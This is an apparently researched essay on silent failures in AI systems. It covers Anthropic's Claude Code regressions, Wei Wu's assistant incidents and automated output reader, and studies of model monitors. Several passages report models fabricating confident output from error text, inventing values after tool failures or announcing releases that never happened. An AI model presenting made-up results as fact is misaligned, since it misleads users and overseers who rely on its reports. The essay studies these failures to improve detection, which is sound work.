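The model has no memory between requests, so Claude Code sends it the whole conversation each time, including its earlier reasoning, so that it has the reasons for each edit. Anthropic's servers temporarily cache the processed text to avoid processing it again with every request. Cherny explained on Hacker News that the cache no longer helps after an hour's pause. A user who then resumed a session of 900,000 tokens would use a large part of their allowance on one message.

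The change was meant to work like this:

1. A user returns to a session after more than an hour.
2. Claude Code removes the old reasoning from the next request, which the servers have to process from scratch anyway.
3. After that, Claude Code goes back to sending the full reasoning history.

The third step never happened. Once a session had been idle for an hour, every later request included an instruction for the servers to keep only the latest block of reasoning.

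Suppose a developer returns from lunch and asks Claude to tidy up some code. Claude works out that it must not rename one function, because another program calls it. Two messages later that reasoning is gone from the history, so Claude may rename the function. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current turn disappeared.

The bug also defeated the purpose of the change. Because Claude Code kept removing reasoning, its requests kept missing the cache. Anthropic believes these misses caused separate complaints that usage limits were running out too fast. Cache misses are easy to count, so an alert on their rate in resumed sessions might have exposed the bug early, but Anthropic doesn't mention having one.

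### Why the checks passed

The change passed several human and automated reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, further automated verification and use by Anthropic's staff. Anthropic explains only some of these misses, so the other explanations in the table are inferences from how the bug worked.

| Check | Probable reason it missed the bug | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | The fault lay in how Claude Code, the servers and the model's reasoning feature worked together, which is hard to see from the changed lines | Partly inferred |
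| Automated review | The reviewer lacked code from other repositories that it needed | Anthropic's later test |
| Unit tests | The clearing step worked correctly each time it ran, but it ran too often | Inferred |
| End-to-end tests | A test had to include an hour's pause and then several messages, since the first one after the pause behaved as intended | Inferred |
| Internal use | Staff often used a different build, and an unrelated experiment on internal servers made the bug harder to reproduce | Anthropic |
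| Tests of the public build | A change in how Claude Code displays reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions | Anthropic |

Anthropic's evaluations (sets of scored tasks) did not reproduce users' problems at first either. An evaluation that runs each task without a break would never trigger this bug.

Idle sessions, which Anthropic calls a corner case, are ordinary for some users. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the developer Willison (2026) estimated that he spent more time in idle sessions than in new ones, and counted 11 open on his computer. A probe that always starts a fresh session would have missed his problem.

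### What users' reports could and could not do

Users noticed the decline before Anthropic's tests detected it. The company began looking into their reports in early March but found them hard to distinguish from the usual level of complaints. It says it could find and fix the problems because users sent feedback from within Claude Code or posted specific, reproducible examples. Finding and confirming the cause of the caching bug still took more than a week, and the bug was live for 15 days.

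The best-known report came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. On 2 April she published an analysis of 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls. According to VentureBeat, it showed Claude reading less code before editing, stopping early more often and apparently reasoning less. Cherny replied that a February change had hidden the reasoning from view without affecting it. Laurenzo and Cherny may both have been partly right. The effort setting had changed, but Laurenzo dated the start of the decline to February, before any of the three faults.

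Other evidence was weaker. On 12 April the company BridgeMind announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% on its benchmark. By Anthropic's dates, none of the three faults was active that day. Paul Calcraft, a software researcher, pointed out that the earlier run had used six tasks and the later one 30. On the six tasks used in both runs, the score had fallen only from 87.6% to 85.4%.

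Users could tell that something was wrong but not what had caused it, because a bug, a changed setting, a hidden display or bad luck could all lead to the same complaints. Some doubted themselves first, which delays reports. Users also can't notice a problem in output that nobody reads. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* quotes a user who warned that in automated pipelines, a drop in quality stays silent "until 3 tasks downstream".

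The fault in the length limit came to light differently, through an evaluation. Anthropic had tested the limit for several weeks without finding a problem. During the investigation, which users had prompted, its engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed the 3% drop. They withdrew the line setting the limit after four days.

### Reviewing the faulty change again

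Anthropic also reran its automated reviewer on the faulty caching change. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given the other repositories it needed, while the older Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, but it is one bug that the investigators already knew about. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 three weeks after the bug went live, so the result doesn't show that the reviewer available in March could have caught it.

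In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic estimates that an automated review of every change would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service.

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that engineers marked less than 1% of Code Review's findings as incorrect. That figure measures false alarms, not missed bugs. The tool was already reviewing nearly every pull request at Anthropic when the company published the figure on 9 March, 17 days before the caching bug went live.

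### Why a small loss is hard to see

Better evaluations would help, but small losses require a surprising number of trials. Suppose the old version of an agent solves 70% of tasks and the new one 67%. A tester wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size (80% power), and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. The number of independent trials needed for each version is roughly

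n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The square brackets contain the variation due to chance. With 0.70 and 0.67, the formula gives about 3,800 trials per version. Because the difference is squared, detecting a loss half as large takes about four times as many.

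Anthropic doesn't say whether its 3% drop means three percentage points or 3% of the score. In the second case, a score of 70% would fall to 67.9%, and detecting that would take about 7,600 trials per version.

Few testers outside the large companies can afford to run 3,800 trials per version. The maker of a public tracker that ran Claude Opus 4.5 on 50 programming tasks a day said on Hacker News that the daily results were too uncertain to be very useful. With 50 tasks and a pass rate of 70%, the margin of error is about 13 points either way. The tracker would need 76 days to collect 3,800 trials, but the longest of the three faults lasted 34 days. At the maker's estimate of $100 to $150 a day, those trials would cost roughly $7,600 to $11,400.

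Testing both versions on the same tasks reduces the number. Some tasks are easy and some are hard, and with separate samples, one version may get more of the easy ones by chance. With paired tasks this can't happen. Tasks that both versions pass or both fail cancel out, and only the disagreements matter. If b is the share of tasks that only the old version passes and c the share that only the new one passes, the number of tasks needed is roughly

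n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (b + c) / (b − c)².

If the versions disagree on 10% of tasks, with b at 6.5% and c at 3.5%, about 870 tasks are enough. If they disagree on 20%, it takes about 1,740. If the two versions' results on a task are unrelated, they disagree on about 43% of tasks, and running both on the same tasks no longer reduces the number needed.

Pairing therefore helps more when an agent consistently passes or fails the same task. In Mehta's repair experiment, failures tended to repeat on the same tasks, which suggests that pairing can help a lot. Pairing also keeps a change in the set of tasks from looking like a change in quality. In the BridgeMind dispute, most of a 15-point drop disappeared when Calcraft compared results on the same tasks, though six tasks are far too few to tell whether the remaining two points were real.

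### Three earlier bugs, in 2025

Something similar had happened to Anthropic eight months earlier. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes three bugs in the servers that run its models:

- From 5 August, a routing error sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer conversations. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first. A routine change to how Anthropic spread the load raised this to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.
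- From 25 August, a wrong setting occasionally made the models produce text that didn't belong, such as Thai characters in an English answer or obvious errors in code.
- In late August, engineers rewrote the code that selects each next token and removed an old workaround, because they thought they had fixed its cause. The workaround had also been hiding a different bug, which sometimes made the system lose the most likely token.

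Again, users complained first, and their reports looked like normal variation. Anthropic began investigating in late August and deployed a fix for the routing error on 4 September, 30 days after the error began. It published the first entry on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), on 9 September, and thanked users there for detailed reports that had helped isolate the bugs.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which made the bugs harder to reproduce.

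The routing error shows how a fault that is serious for a few users can be hard to detect in an average. Suppose, for illustration, that it cut the success rate of affected requests from 70% to 40%. With 0.8% of requests affected, the overall rate would fall by only 0.24 points, and detecting that drop would take about 570,000 trials per version. A tester who knew which requests to compare would need about 40 in each group. Affected users were well placed to notice the fault because the system tended to keep sending their follow-up messages to the same wrong server.

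After these bugs, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on its production systems. These would help detect another routing error. But the faults of 2026 were in Claude Code and did not affect the API, which other programs use to access the models directly, so evaluations that called the API would not have detected them.

### The first response and the remedies

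Before the April account, Anthropic had mostly defended its changes. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reports Cherny as saying that the company had lowered the default effort because users complained about token use, and had announced the change in a pop-up. Other staff denied that Anthropic weakened its models to cope with demand. The later account does not contradict these statements, but they left out the caching bug, which Anthropic explained in full only 13 days after fixing it.

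*Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some users accused Anthropic of gaslighting them and several said they had cancelled their subscriptions. Anthropic rejected the charge that it had not been transparent, pointing to its detailed account. LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argues that such an account is not enough, because developers need a signal while the problem is happening. This objection is fair, since a developer who knew in late March that Claude Code had a fault could have checked its work more carefully or started fresh sessions.

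Anthropic reset all subscribers' usage limits and opened an account on X to explain product decisions. It also announced changes to its testing:

- More of its staff will use the exact public build of Claude Code.
- Every change to the system prompt will go through a broad set of evaluations for each model.
- Changes that might reduce the quality of results will get a trial period and a gradual release.
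- The automated reviewer will be able to read additional repositories.

The evaluations address the length limit most directly, if they include enough tasks to detect a small drop in quality. A gradual release might have shown that users disliked the lower effort setting before it reached everyone.

Staff who use the public build might still have missed the caching bug, because the display change suppressed it in most command-line sessions there too. Giving the reviewer access to more code should help, as the repeat review suggests. A more direct safeguard, which Anthropic's list doesn't include, would be a test that resumes an idle session, sends several messages and checks that the history still contains the reasoning since the break.

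## Twenty-two silent failures in one AI assistant system

The personal assistant described in *When Errors Become Narratives* has only one user, the independent researcher Wei Wu, who also runs it, whereas Claude Code had many users who could complain. Wu built it with Claude on top of OpenClaw, an open-source framework for AI agents that people talk to through apps such as WhatsApp. The assistant has run on a single Mac since March 2026. About 40 scheduled jobs gather material, file it as notes and send Wu digests. Claude helps write the code, while other models, mainly from the Qwen3 family, write the digests and answer Wu's messages.

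By June the system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 other automatic checks on its code and settings. Wu still documented 22 incidents between 9 April and 2 June in which the live system failed for a time while every automatic indicator stayed normal. For each incident, Wu and Claude traced the chain of causes from the first fault to what Wu saw on the screen.

### Five ways for an error to escape notice

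Wu and Claude first grouped the incidents by the program that failed. The same mistakes kept appearing in unrelated jobs, so they regrouped the incidents by how each error had escaped notice.

| Class | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Platform quirk | 1 | A text tool on the Mac stopped at an invalid character and took the monitoring script down with it for seven days |
| Wrong assumption | 4 | A program assumed that a model's reply always had the same number of lines per item |
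| Swallowed or diluted error | 5 | An alert reached Wu without the cause of the failure |
| Fabrication | 4 | A model turned error messages into a news analysis |
| Skipped step or blocked diagnosis | 8 | Backups failed for 60 days while the diagnostic tools returned nothing |

The program in the second row found each item's title by counting lines. When the model left out a line, every later field moved by one place, and Wu received messages with a separator where the title should have been. In a similar incident, Wu received three message windows instead of four, while 12 tests passed because they used a heading format that the live program never produces.

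In the third row, an evening digest failed two days running with the message "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway". The main model provider was unavailable, and daytime jobs had used up the backup provider's free quota. The backup provider's reply included the reason, but three programs relayed the error and each dropped part of the explanation. Wu counts this failure as silent because the alert contained nothing to act on, but concedes that others might classify two or three of the incidents differently.

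### An error message becomes a news analysis

Every night, one job has a language model pick out noteworthy points, which Wu calls signals, from about 290 notes. The model then writes an analysis that connects them. One night it went like this:

1. Text copied from a website contained a malformed character. It caused an error while the job was writing its request to the model, so the job sent an incomplete request.
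2. The program that forwards requests to the models rejected it with the message "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
3. The job logged the error. But it printed its log messages to the same output as its results, so the calling script saved the error messages as signals.
4. The model that writes the analysis received these error messages along with instructions to find common themes. It produced a confident piece about a "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.
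5. The system sent the piece to Wu as an ordinary digest.

The third step turns on a detail of the shell, the language in which the script was written. In simplified form:

```
log() { echo "$1"; }
signals=$(collect_signals)
```

The second line stores everything that `collect_signals` prints, including messages from `log`. Adding `>&2` to the first line sends those messages to a separate error stream, which the second line does not store. Wu made several other repairs but considers this one the most important because it breaks the chain whatever the original error was.

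Wu calls this type of failure "fail-plausible". The user gets no sign of trouble, as in an ordinary gray failure, and also gets a false report that looks like normal output.

The other three fabrications began differently. In one, the system had stored an automatic alert in the chat history as if it were part of the conversation. Thirty-six minutes later, Wu asked an unrelated question about software architecture, and the model replied with instructions to change a Mac security setting. In another, a model given a list of research papers announced a software release that had never happened. In the third, a weekly review failed, and a simple fallback script, not a language model, sent out leftover headings as if they were the review and recorded that a model had written them.

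Wu argues that the models did what their training prepared them to do, which is to continue the text they receive, and that the fault lay in the text the system gave them. Controlled experiments partly support this. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash look up values, such as an account balance, with a tool that never returned a usable one. When the tool returned an error, the model always reported it honestly. When the tool returned "ok" with the value blanked out, 45.3% of replies were dishonest, meaning they presented a value anyway or gave a false reason for withholding it. When the value was garbled, 23.3% were dishonest. The platform crisis resembles the garbled-value case, because error text had replaced the data and nothing marked it as a failure.

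In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four agents real files, databases and web services, and made those tools fail in 2,100 runs. The agents stated a wrong answer as fact in 17.3% of the runs, and in 38.3% of the runs where a tool was set to return incomplete data. One agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750 because it had received only half the rows. When the operating system refused access to a file, agents admitted failure in 78.1% of runs.

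None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated least often, in 5.5% of runs, but the rate was 27.2% in runs with incomplete data.

A prompt can help when the model can tell that something is wrong. Sethi and colleagues required the model to begin each answer by stating whether the lookup had succeeded, and dishonest replies fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. Kaynar and colleagues told agents never to invent values, which reduced fabrication overall but not when the data was incomplete. An agent can follow that instruction and still be wrong, because a partial table can look complete.

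Public services also return misleading successes of this kind. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* reports that 11 of 15 public research databases returned a success code and the wrong data for at least one query containing a plausible mistake. In the worst case, a database ignored a misnamed filter and returned a count 691 times too large.

### Thirteen hours without a reply

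In another incident, the agent finished handling an alert and wrote "task complete" in HEARTBEAT.md. The agent treated this as a scratch file, but OpenClaw reserves the name. According to OpenClaw's *HEARTBEAT.md template*, users list tasks in the file for the agent to check periodically, and leave it empty or containing only comments to skip these checks.

Because the file now contained text, OpenClaw instructed the model to send a fixed acknowledgement whenever nothing needed attention. The gateway, the program that delivers messages, deletes this acknowledgement from outgoing messages. The model began answering Wu's own messages with it, so the gateway deleted every answer and Wu received no reply for 13 hours.

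Every component worked as designed. A health check on the model or the gateway would have passed, because the model was answering and the gateway was processing its answers. An end-to-end probe that sent a message and waited for a reply would have failed on the first attempt. Wu fixed the problem by intercepting any attempt by the agent to write to the file and replacing the text with a comment.

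### Sixty days of failed backups

In the longest incident, backups to an external disk failed because the operating system refused permission. Wu and Claude investigated six possible causes over several weeks, including the disk's format, file ownership, locks held by other programs and a loose connection. They used the data to rule out each one. They did find and repair a problem with file ownership, but the backups kept failing.

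The explanation was in the Mac's security log. By default, macOS does not give full disk access to programs started by its scheduler, cron. The restriction applied to both the backup job and the tools that Wu and Claude were using to diagnose it. For instance, a tool that lists open files could not access the disk and returned an empty list, which the diagnostic script recorded as a normal result.

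This is the same confusion as with the warehouse job's empty list. Here it also misled the people looking for the fault, because an empty list of open files suggests that no other program is using the disk. Wu's diagnostic tools now record denied access as a separate result. By coincidence, the model's fabricated reply about the alert had included an instruction to change the setting behind this failure.

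The 60-day figure is closer to the time it took to find the cause than to a time to detection in the usual sense. *When Errors Become Narratives* describes the period as both a silence and an investigation, so Wu must have known for several weeks that the backups were failing.

### Trigger, amplifier and concealer

Wu found that nearly every incident had three kinds of cause: an event that started the failure (the trigger), a design flaw that let it spread (the amplifier), and something that kept people from noticing it (the concealer). The table lists these causes for the three incidents above. Wu names some of them, and the others follow from the descriptions.

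| Incident | Trigger | Amplifier | Concealer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform crisis | A malformed character | Log messages mixed with data | A digest that looked normal |
| No replies | A note in the wrong file | The agent could write to a control file | The gateway deleted the acknowledgements |
| Failed backups | macOS refused access | The diagnostic tools had the same restriction | The script recorded empty output as normal |

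Repairing only the trigger leaves the amplifier and concealer in place for the next trigger. If Wu had only removed malformed characters from copied text, the nightly job would have avoided that error. But a network timeout would still have produced an error message, the script would still have saved it as a signal, and a model might have written about an internet outage. The number of possible triggers is unlimited, but a system has a limited number of amplifiers and concealers, and its owner can change them.

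According to Wu, every failure that recurred during the study had been fixed only at its trigger. In one case, a script used a Python module without importing it, and Wu and Claude corrected that script. Two days later, an automatic tool made the same mistake in eight scripts. Each had a safeguard that skipped a new validation step if the step caused an error, so all eight scripts ran without the validation and every test passed.

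To prevent recurrences, Wu turned lessons into general rules and then, where possible, into programs that scan the whole codebase for violations. By June there were 23 rules and 14 scanners, and no failure covered by a scanner had returned. This is encouraging, but most of the scanners were at most a few weeks old.

Claude's involvement seems to have made quick repairs of the trigger more tempting. Wu writes that an AI collaborator will readily match a symptom to a plausible fix, and describes five successive fixes for a problem that copying a single file would have solved. Partly for this reason, Wu requires a full account of the causes before anyone changes the code. Wu doesn't say which faults Claude introduced or compare the system with one that people maintain alone.

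### Who noticed, and what the checks did

Wu estimates that a person found about 70% of the failures by looking at the assistant's output. Sometimes the text seemed wrong, as when a digest "looked shallow", and sometimes something was missing, such as the previous day's analysis. Wu set aside half an hour a week to read the output as a user would, and this kept finding more than the automatic checks did.

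*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), a larger study of other systems, found that people rather than monitors had reported 38.3% of incidents. A lower share than Wu's 70% is to be expected, because the larger study also covers failures that set off alarms, while Wu's figure covers only failures that the monitors had missed.

The same selection affects another of Wu's main findings. Wu judged that the checks already in place could have fully prevented none of the first 15 incidents. But an incident entered the study only if every indicator had stayed good, so a result near zero was almost guaranteed. The reasons for the misses are more informative. In 12 of the 15 cases, nobody had written a check for that kind of problem, so running the existing checks more often would not have helped.

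Wu also judged that the checks added afterwards would protect, at least partly, against a recurrence of 13 of the 15. In a separate trial, Wu and Claude planted 16 failures, ten of them replays of known incidents. The system caught all 16, but only after they added checks for some it had missed.

Some of the checks had never checked anything. The program that ran them looked for each check's code under one name in a settings file, while 67 of the 827 checks had their code under another. In simplified form, with invented names:

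```
code = check.get("code", "")
exec(code)
report("pass")
```

If the entry has no `code` field, the first line supplies an empty string. Python can run an empty string without an error, so the check passes. These 67 checks passed this way for months. Wu discovered them after deliberately breaking the rule that a new check was supposed to enforce and seeing the check still pass.

*RTj* (2019), a tool that finds "rotten green tests" in Java programs, had already identified this problem in 427 tests, which passed although some of their assertions never ran. In one, the list to be checked was always empty. A count of passing tests or checks is therefore a poor measure of how much they cover, and Wu's total of 827 overstated the system's protection by about 8%.

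Wu kept finding such checks after the study ended. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026), a follow-up mainly about an automatic reader for the assistant's output, describes an alert for the complete loss of the language model. The alert searched the logs for a phrase that the monitored program had never written, but its unit test passed because the test supplied the phrase. A weekly health report showed good results for three months because it was testing the last backup model instead of the main one.

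### What the sample can show

The 22 incidents come from one system on one computer over eight weeks. Wu was its operator and only user, and was unusually attentive. Someone who skimmed the digests might have found far fewer than 70% of the failures, or found them much later. Wu presents the 70% figure as proof that a person can outperform a large set of automatic checks, which the evidence supports, and not as an estimate for other systems.

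Wu and Claude built the system, explained its failures and judged their own repairs. They also classified the incidents without an independent check, and Claude drafted the manuscript under Wu's supervision. They published the incident reports and the code, so others can check the counts and dates. It is harder to check the classification or whether a repair would prevent a recurrence.

The sample leaves out failures that the tests caught, which is reasonable in a study of silent failures, but it means the study can't show how well the tests worked overall. It also leaves out failures that were still silent in June, which are likely to include the longest. Wu reports that failures stayed silent for 13 hours to 60 days, although the study also describes a nine-hour outage. The 60-day maximum covers only failures that somebody had found.

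A later discovery confirms this. On 28 September, Wu found that two jobs had been saving empty notes for about five months. They called the program that stores notes with options it didn't support. The program discarded the content, saved a note containing only the name of the first option, printed "recorded" and reported success. It did this 327 times, and the weekly review and nightly analysis used these notes. Wu noticed only because a count that should have been positive was zero during an unrelated check.

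Five months before late September is late April, so this failure was probably under way for most of the study period. It lasted more than twice as long as the longest failure in the sample.

### Similar faults in model-serving systems

In *Failure Atlas*, Pandey and Singh (2026) catalogue failures in a different part of AI systems, the gateways that forward requests from applications to several model providers. Unlike Wu, they classify each failure by where it begins. They also record whether it is loud, meaning that ordinary monitoring shows it, or silent.

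| Failure | Where it begins | Type | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations overwrite each other | Stored conversation history | Silent | Own stress test |
| Separate tool calls merge into one | Streaming of replies | Silent | Bug report |
| All clients retry at the same moment | Usage limits and costs | Loud | Own stress test |
| The count of active requests never falls after errors | Usage limits and costs | Loud | Bug report |
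| One slow call holds up all others | Network | Loud | Bug report |

The first failure was a race condition, like the one in ZooKeeper. Several conversations shared one message store, and a slow request could overwrite what a faster one had just saved. This caused almost no problems with five conversations at once, but with 100, the measure of how well conversations kept their context fell to about 28%, although every request returned a success code. Pandey and Singh noticed only because they were running a benchmark that measured context retention.

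In the second, a gateway gave every tool call in a reply the number 0, so the receiving program joined the instructions for separate calls into one unreadable text. This caused an error on the next turn, and developers looked for a network fault. The failure is silent only at first, and its later stage resembles Wu's diluted errors.

Pandey and Singh conclude that the most severe failures in these systems are silent. Five entries can't establish this, and three of them are loud, including two that could lock users out altogether. Pandey and Singh also left severity out of their scheme because they thought detectability almost entirely determined it, so they partly assumed their conclusion. The main text and the appendix also attribute the slow-call failure to different bugs.

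*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) analyses a larger set of incidents, 156 from three months at one service that runs AI models. It is less useful for this question because it covers only incidents that the operator rated as highly severe, which excludes any failure the operator hadn't noticed.

Pandey and Singh's catalogue allows for failures in the model's own behaviour, but they found no case that met their standard, which requires a specific, documented failure with a known mechanism. As with Claude Code, complaints that a model has got worse rarely identify a cause. The fabrications Wu describes would probably not have counted as failures of this kind. A model wrote the false text in three of the four, but by Wu's account each began with something the surrounding software had given the model.

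## An automated reader for the assistant's output

Wu found about 70% of the assistant's silent failures by reading its output and then tried to automate that reading. Wu's *Mechanizing the User's Eye* describes the resulting program, which checks the assistant's digests and analyses every morning for fail-plausible output such as the invented Hugging Face crisis.

### Text rules first, then a model

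Five fixed text rules scan the output, and a language model, the judge, examines what they flag. Wu derived the rules from past incidents.

| What the rule looks for | Example |
|---|---|
| Error text in the content | "Bad JSON" in a news analysis |
| Too much certainty for the source | A blog post introduced with "research shows" |
| Phrases from earlier fabrications | The announcement of a software release that never happened |
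| Forced comparisons | "X is essentially Y", with no label for the strength of the evidence |
| Empty or repetitive structure | Headings with no text under them |

The judge checks, among other things, whether the source material supports the text and whether the text answers something nobody asked. It has to quote the passages it flags. Ordinary code then searches the output for each quote and discards any it can't find. If no quotes remain, the flag doesn't count.

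This precaution is sensible because models invent supporting text. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested models on checking legal citations. For roughly two-thirds of the wrong page references they missed, the models claimed that the page "expressly states" something that was not there.

But the search only proves that the quoted words exist. The reader is part of a larger daily monitoring program, which once read only the first 2,000 characters of a sound text. That sample ended mid-word, and the program reported that the text was cut off. A quote of the sample's last few words would have passed the search. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) measured the effect of a related rule, which required a judge to cite a numbered source sentence for every complaint. The rule reduced false complaints only from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer.

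The judge doesn't run on days when no rule fires, so those days use no model calls. But an invented story that triggers no rule normally won't reach the judge.

### What a reader of text can see

Wu reviewed 24 incidents, the 22 from the first study and two later ones, and recorded whether each had left text that the reader could have checked. In 3 of them, the faulty text was in the digests and analyses that the reader scans. In 5, some of the faulty text was elsewhere, for example in chat replies. The other 16 had left nothing to read, because a failed backup or a job that nobody scheduled produces no text.

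Even a perfect automated reader would therefore have missed two-thirds of these incidents. This is compatible with the 70% that a person found, because the automated reader examines only existing texts, and a person also notices when something is missing.

### How little a small test proves

Wu tested the text rules, without the judge, on 14 stored texts before using the reader on live output. The table's last column gives one-sided 95% bounds on the true rates.

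| Stored texts | Number | Flagged | What the result is compatible with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known failures | 6 | 6 | A detection rate of at least 61% |
| Sound texts | 4 | 0 | A false alarm rate of up to 53% |
| New kinds of failure | 4 | 0 | A detection rate of up to 53% |

The new kinds included an invented conference acceptance and an error message paraphrased in ordinary words. The wording of an invented acceptance does not distinguish it from a real one.

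The bounds come from a formula that Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, explain for small drug trials in which no patient suffers a side effect. If the true rate is π, the chance of seeing no events in n independent cases is (1 − π)^n. The upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

π = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

With no false alarms in four sound texts, the upper bound on the false alarm rate is 1 − 0.473, or about 53%. Rules that wrongly flagged half of all sound texts would still raise no alarm on four in a row about 6% of the time. For six detections out of six, the lower bound on the detection rate is the value d at which d^6 = 0.05, or about 61%. To show that the false alarm rate is below 1%, Wu would need 299 sound texts with no alarms.

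The real uncertainty is larger, because the formula assumes a random sample. Wu had written the rules with these known failures in mind, so catching them shows mainly that the rules work as intended. The zero for new failures also results partly from how Wu defined that group, which includes a failure only if no rule had been designed for it. Future cases that the rules can't catch will go there too.

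Wu also switched off the rules that caught the known failures, one at a time, and each time the corresponding failure went undetected. This sabotage test shows that the rules do detect failures, unlike the 67 empty checks in the first study, but it doesn't show that they would catch the same kind of failure in different words.

The first live run, on 29 June, produced a false alarm that the four sound texts had not revealed. About ten sources used star ratings, and the rule against repetitive text flagged the repeated ratings. The alarm would have come back every day. Wu changed the rule the same day so that it ignores repeated ratings but still flags repeated sentences.

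### Rules fixed before the results

The reader started in a trial mode, in which its alarms appeared in a separate part of the daily report but did not lower the assistant's quality score or alert anyone. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) suggests a similar "silent mode" for model judges in clinics, where the judge assesses real cases but clinicians don't see its results.

Wu had built the reader and would also decide whether to put it into force, which creates a temptation to read the results generously. To limit this, Wu set three conditions before looking at the trial data:

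1. No recurring false alarm remains unfixed.
2. The trial has produced at least one confirmed true alarm, or no alarms at all.
3. Days without alarms cost almost nothing in model calls.

The trial ran for 26 days, from 30 June to 25 July, without an alarm. Wu checked the conditions on 24 July, found that all three held, and put the reader into regular use. Its first full day of regular use was 26 July.

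A reader that could never raise an alarm would also have met all three conditions. Wu accepted a trial with no alarms because a reader without false alarms does no harm, and because waiting indefinitely for a true alarm would also introduce bias. This is reasonable if the worry is false alarms, but the trial doesn't show whether the reader can detect bad text. Wu could have tested that by planting a known bad text in the live output.

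Wu also fixed rules for analysing the period in force. One person would judge each alarm on the day it came, and unclear cases would not count. If a person found a failure within the reader's scope before the reader did, it would count as a miss. If the period was quiet, Wu would have to report a lack of evidence, not a success.

The study's abstract says Wu froze these rules before the period began, but the text dates them to 31 July, five days after the start. There were no alarms to classify, so the delay probably made no difference.

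### Twelve days without an alarm

Wu planned to analyse 14 days in force but obtained 12. The rules excluded the first day because the program had not yet recorded which mode it was in, and the last was lost when the Mac was shut down. The reader raised no alarm on the 12 days.

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct:

precision = true alarms / (true alarms + false alarms).

If the reader raises no alarms, its precision is 0/0, which is undefined. It would be accurate to say that the reader had raised no false alarms, but misleading to call that 100% precision. Wu reports no precision figure.

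By 5 October the reader had been in force for another 56 recorded days without an alarm, or 94 including the trial. If the days are comparable, the same formula puts the chance of a false alarm on a given day below about 3%.

It says much less about whether the assistant is healthy. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the assistant has a silent failure, and that the reader would catch every failure that leaves at least some text, which was a third of Wu's incidents. It would then stay silent for the other two-thirds. After a quiet period, the chance of a failure is still

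(0.5 × 2/3) / (0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5) = 40%.

At least one failure was under way throughout the trial and the 12 days, that of the two jobs that saved empty notes for about five months.

People also kept finding faults in texts that the reader scanned. On 18 August, Wu noticed that a nightly analysis used an invented label for a source's reliability and rated a social media post too highly. Wu added a sixth rule that day. Later that month, Wu noticed that nearly all the analysis's citations came from a single month. The first repair passed 22 new tests, but none of them checked which months the user would see, and the program now favoured the other end of its archive.

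### Ten failures of the reader itself

*When Errors Become Narratives* warned that a model judge can fail in the same ways as the system it watches. Wu then documented ten silent failures of the reader and the daily program around it.

| Failure | How it came to light |
|---|---|
| The program looked for the list of jobs in the wrong place and scanned three disabled ones for five days | Its model mentioned an outdated warning, which Wu followed up |
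| It reported a complete text as cut off | Wu checked the text |
| Preview runs wrote to the live records | Code audit |
| Automatic tests added invented failures to the live score history for about two months | Wu examined the data before putting the reader into force |
| The switch from trial mode was not connected | Wu checked the switch before using it |
| Alarms could not affect the score | Code audit on the first day in force |
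| The judge's confidence that a text was sound appeared as confidence that it was faulty | The same audit |
| If saving the daily report failed, the program recorded success | Code audit |
| It twice accused a working mechanism of failing | Wu read the reports critically |
| It did not recognise several of the codes that jobs use to report failure | Code audit |

The switch was a setting in a file that the reader's launcher never loaded. In simplified form, with invented names:

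```
mode = settings.get("READER_MODE", "trial")
```

The program uses "trial" when the setting is missing, so the trial worked only because of that default. If Wu had changed the setting to "on" without checking, the reader would have stayed in trial mode, and its silence would have looked the same as if it were on.

Wu connected the switch, but on the first day in force the alarms still had no effect on the score, because two steps were in the wrong order:

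```
prompt = build_scoring_prompt(problems)
problems += reader_alarms
score = ask_model(prompt)
```

The program wrote the request for a score before it added the reader's alarms to the list of problems. The alarms would therefore never have reached the scoring model, although according to the report they affected the score. There were no alarms that day, so the scores looked correct.

The false alarms came from a fixed rule in the daily program. The assistant keeps a list of links so that it doesn't analyse the same one twice in 14 days, and the rule was meant to detect when that list failed. On 6 July the rule reported a failure based on two dates from before the list existed. It then detected a real error in the list, which Wu fixed. On 9 July it raised another false alarm, about a duplicate that the error had let through before the fix.

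Wu's draft listed eight failures, and a comparison with the project's change records turned up two more. An eleventh was found on 28 September. When a source ran several times a day, the reader had checked only the last section of its output, so when it reported no problems, it had sometimes not read all of the text.

### What this means for using one model to watch another

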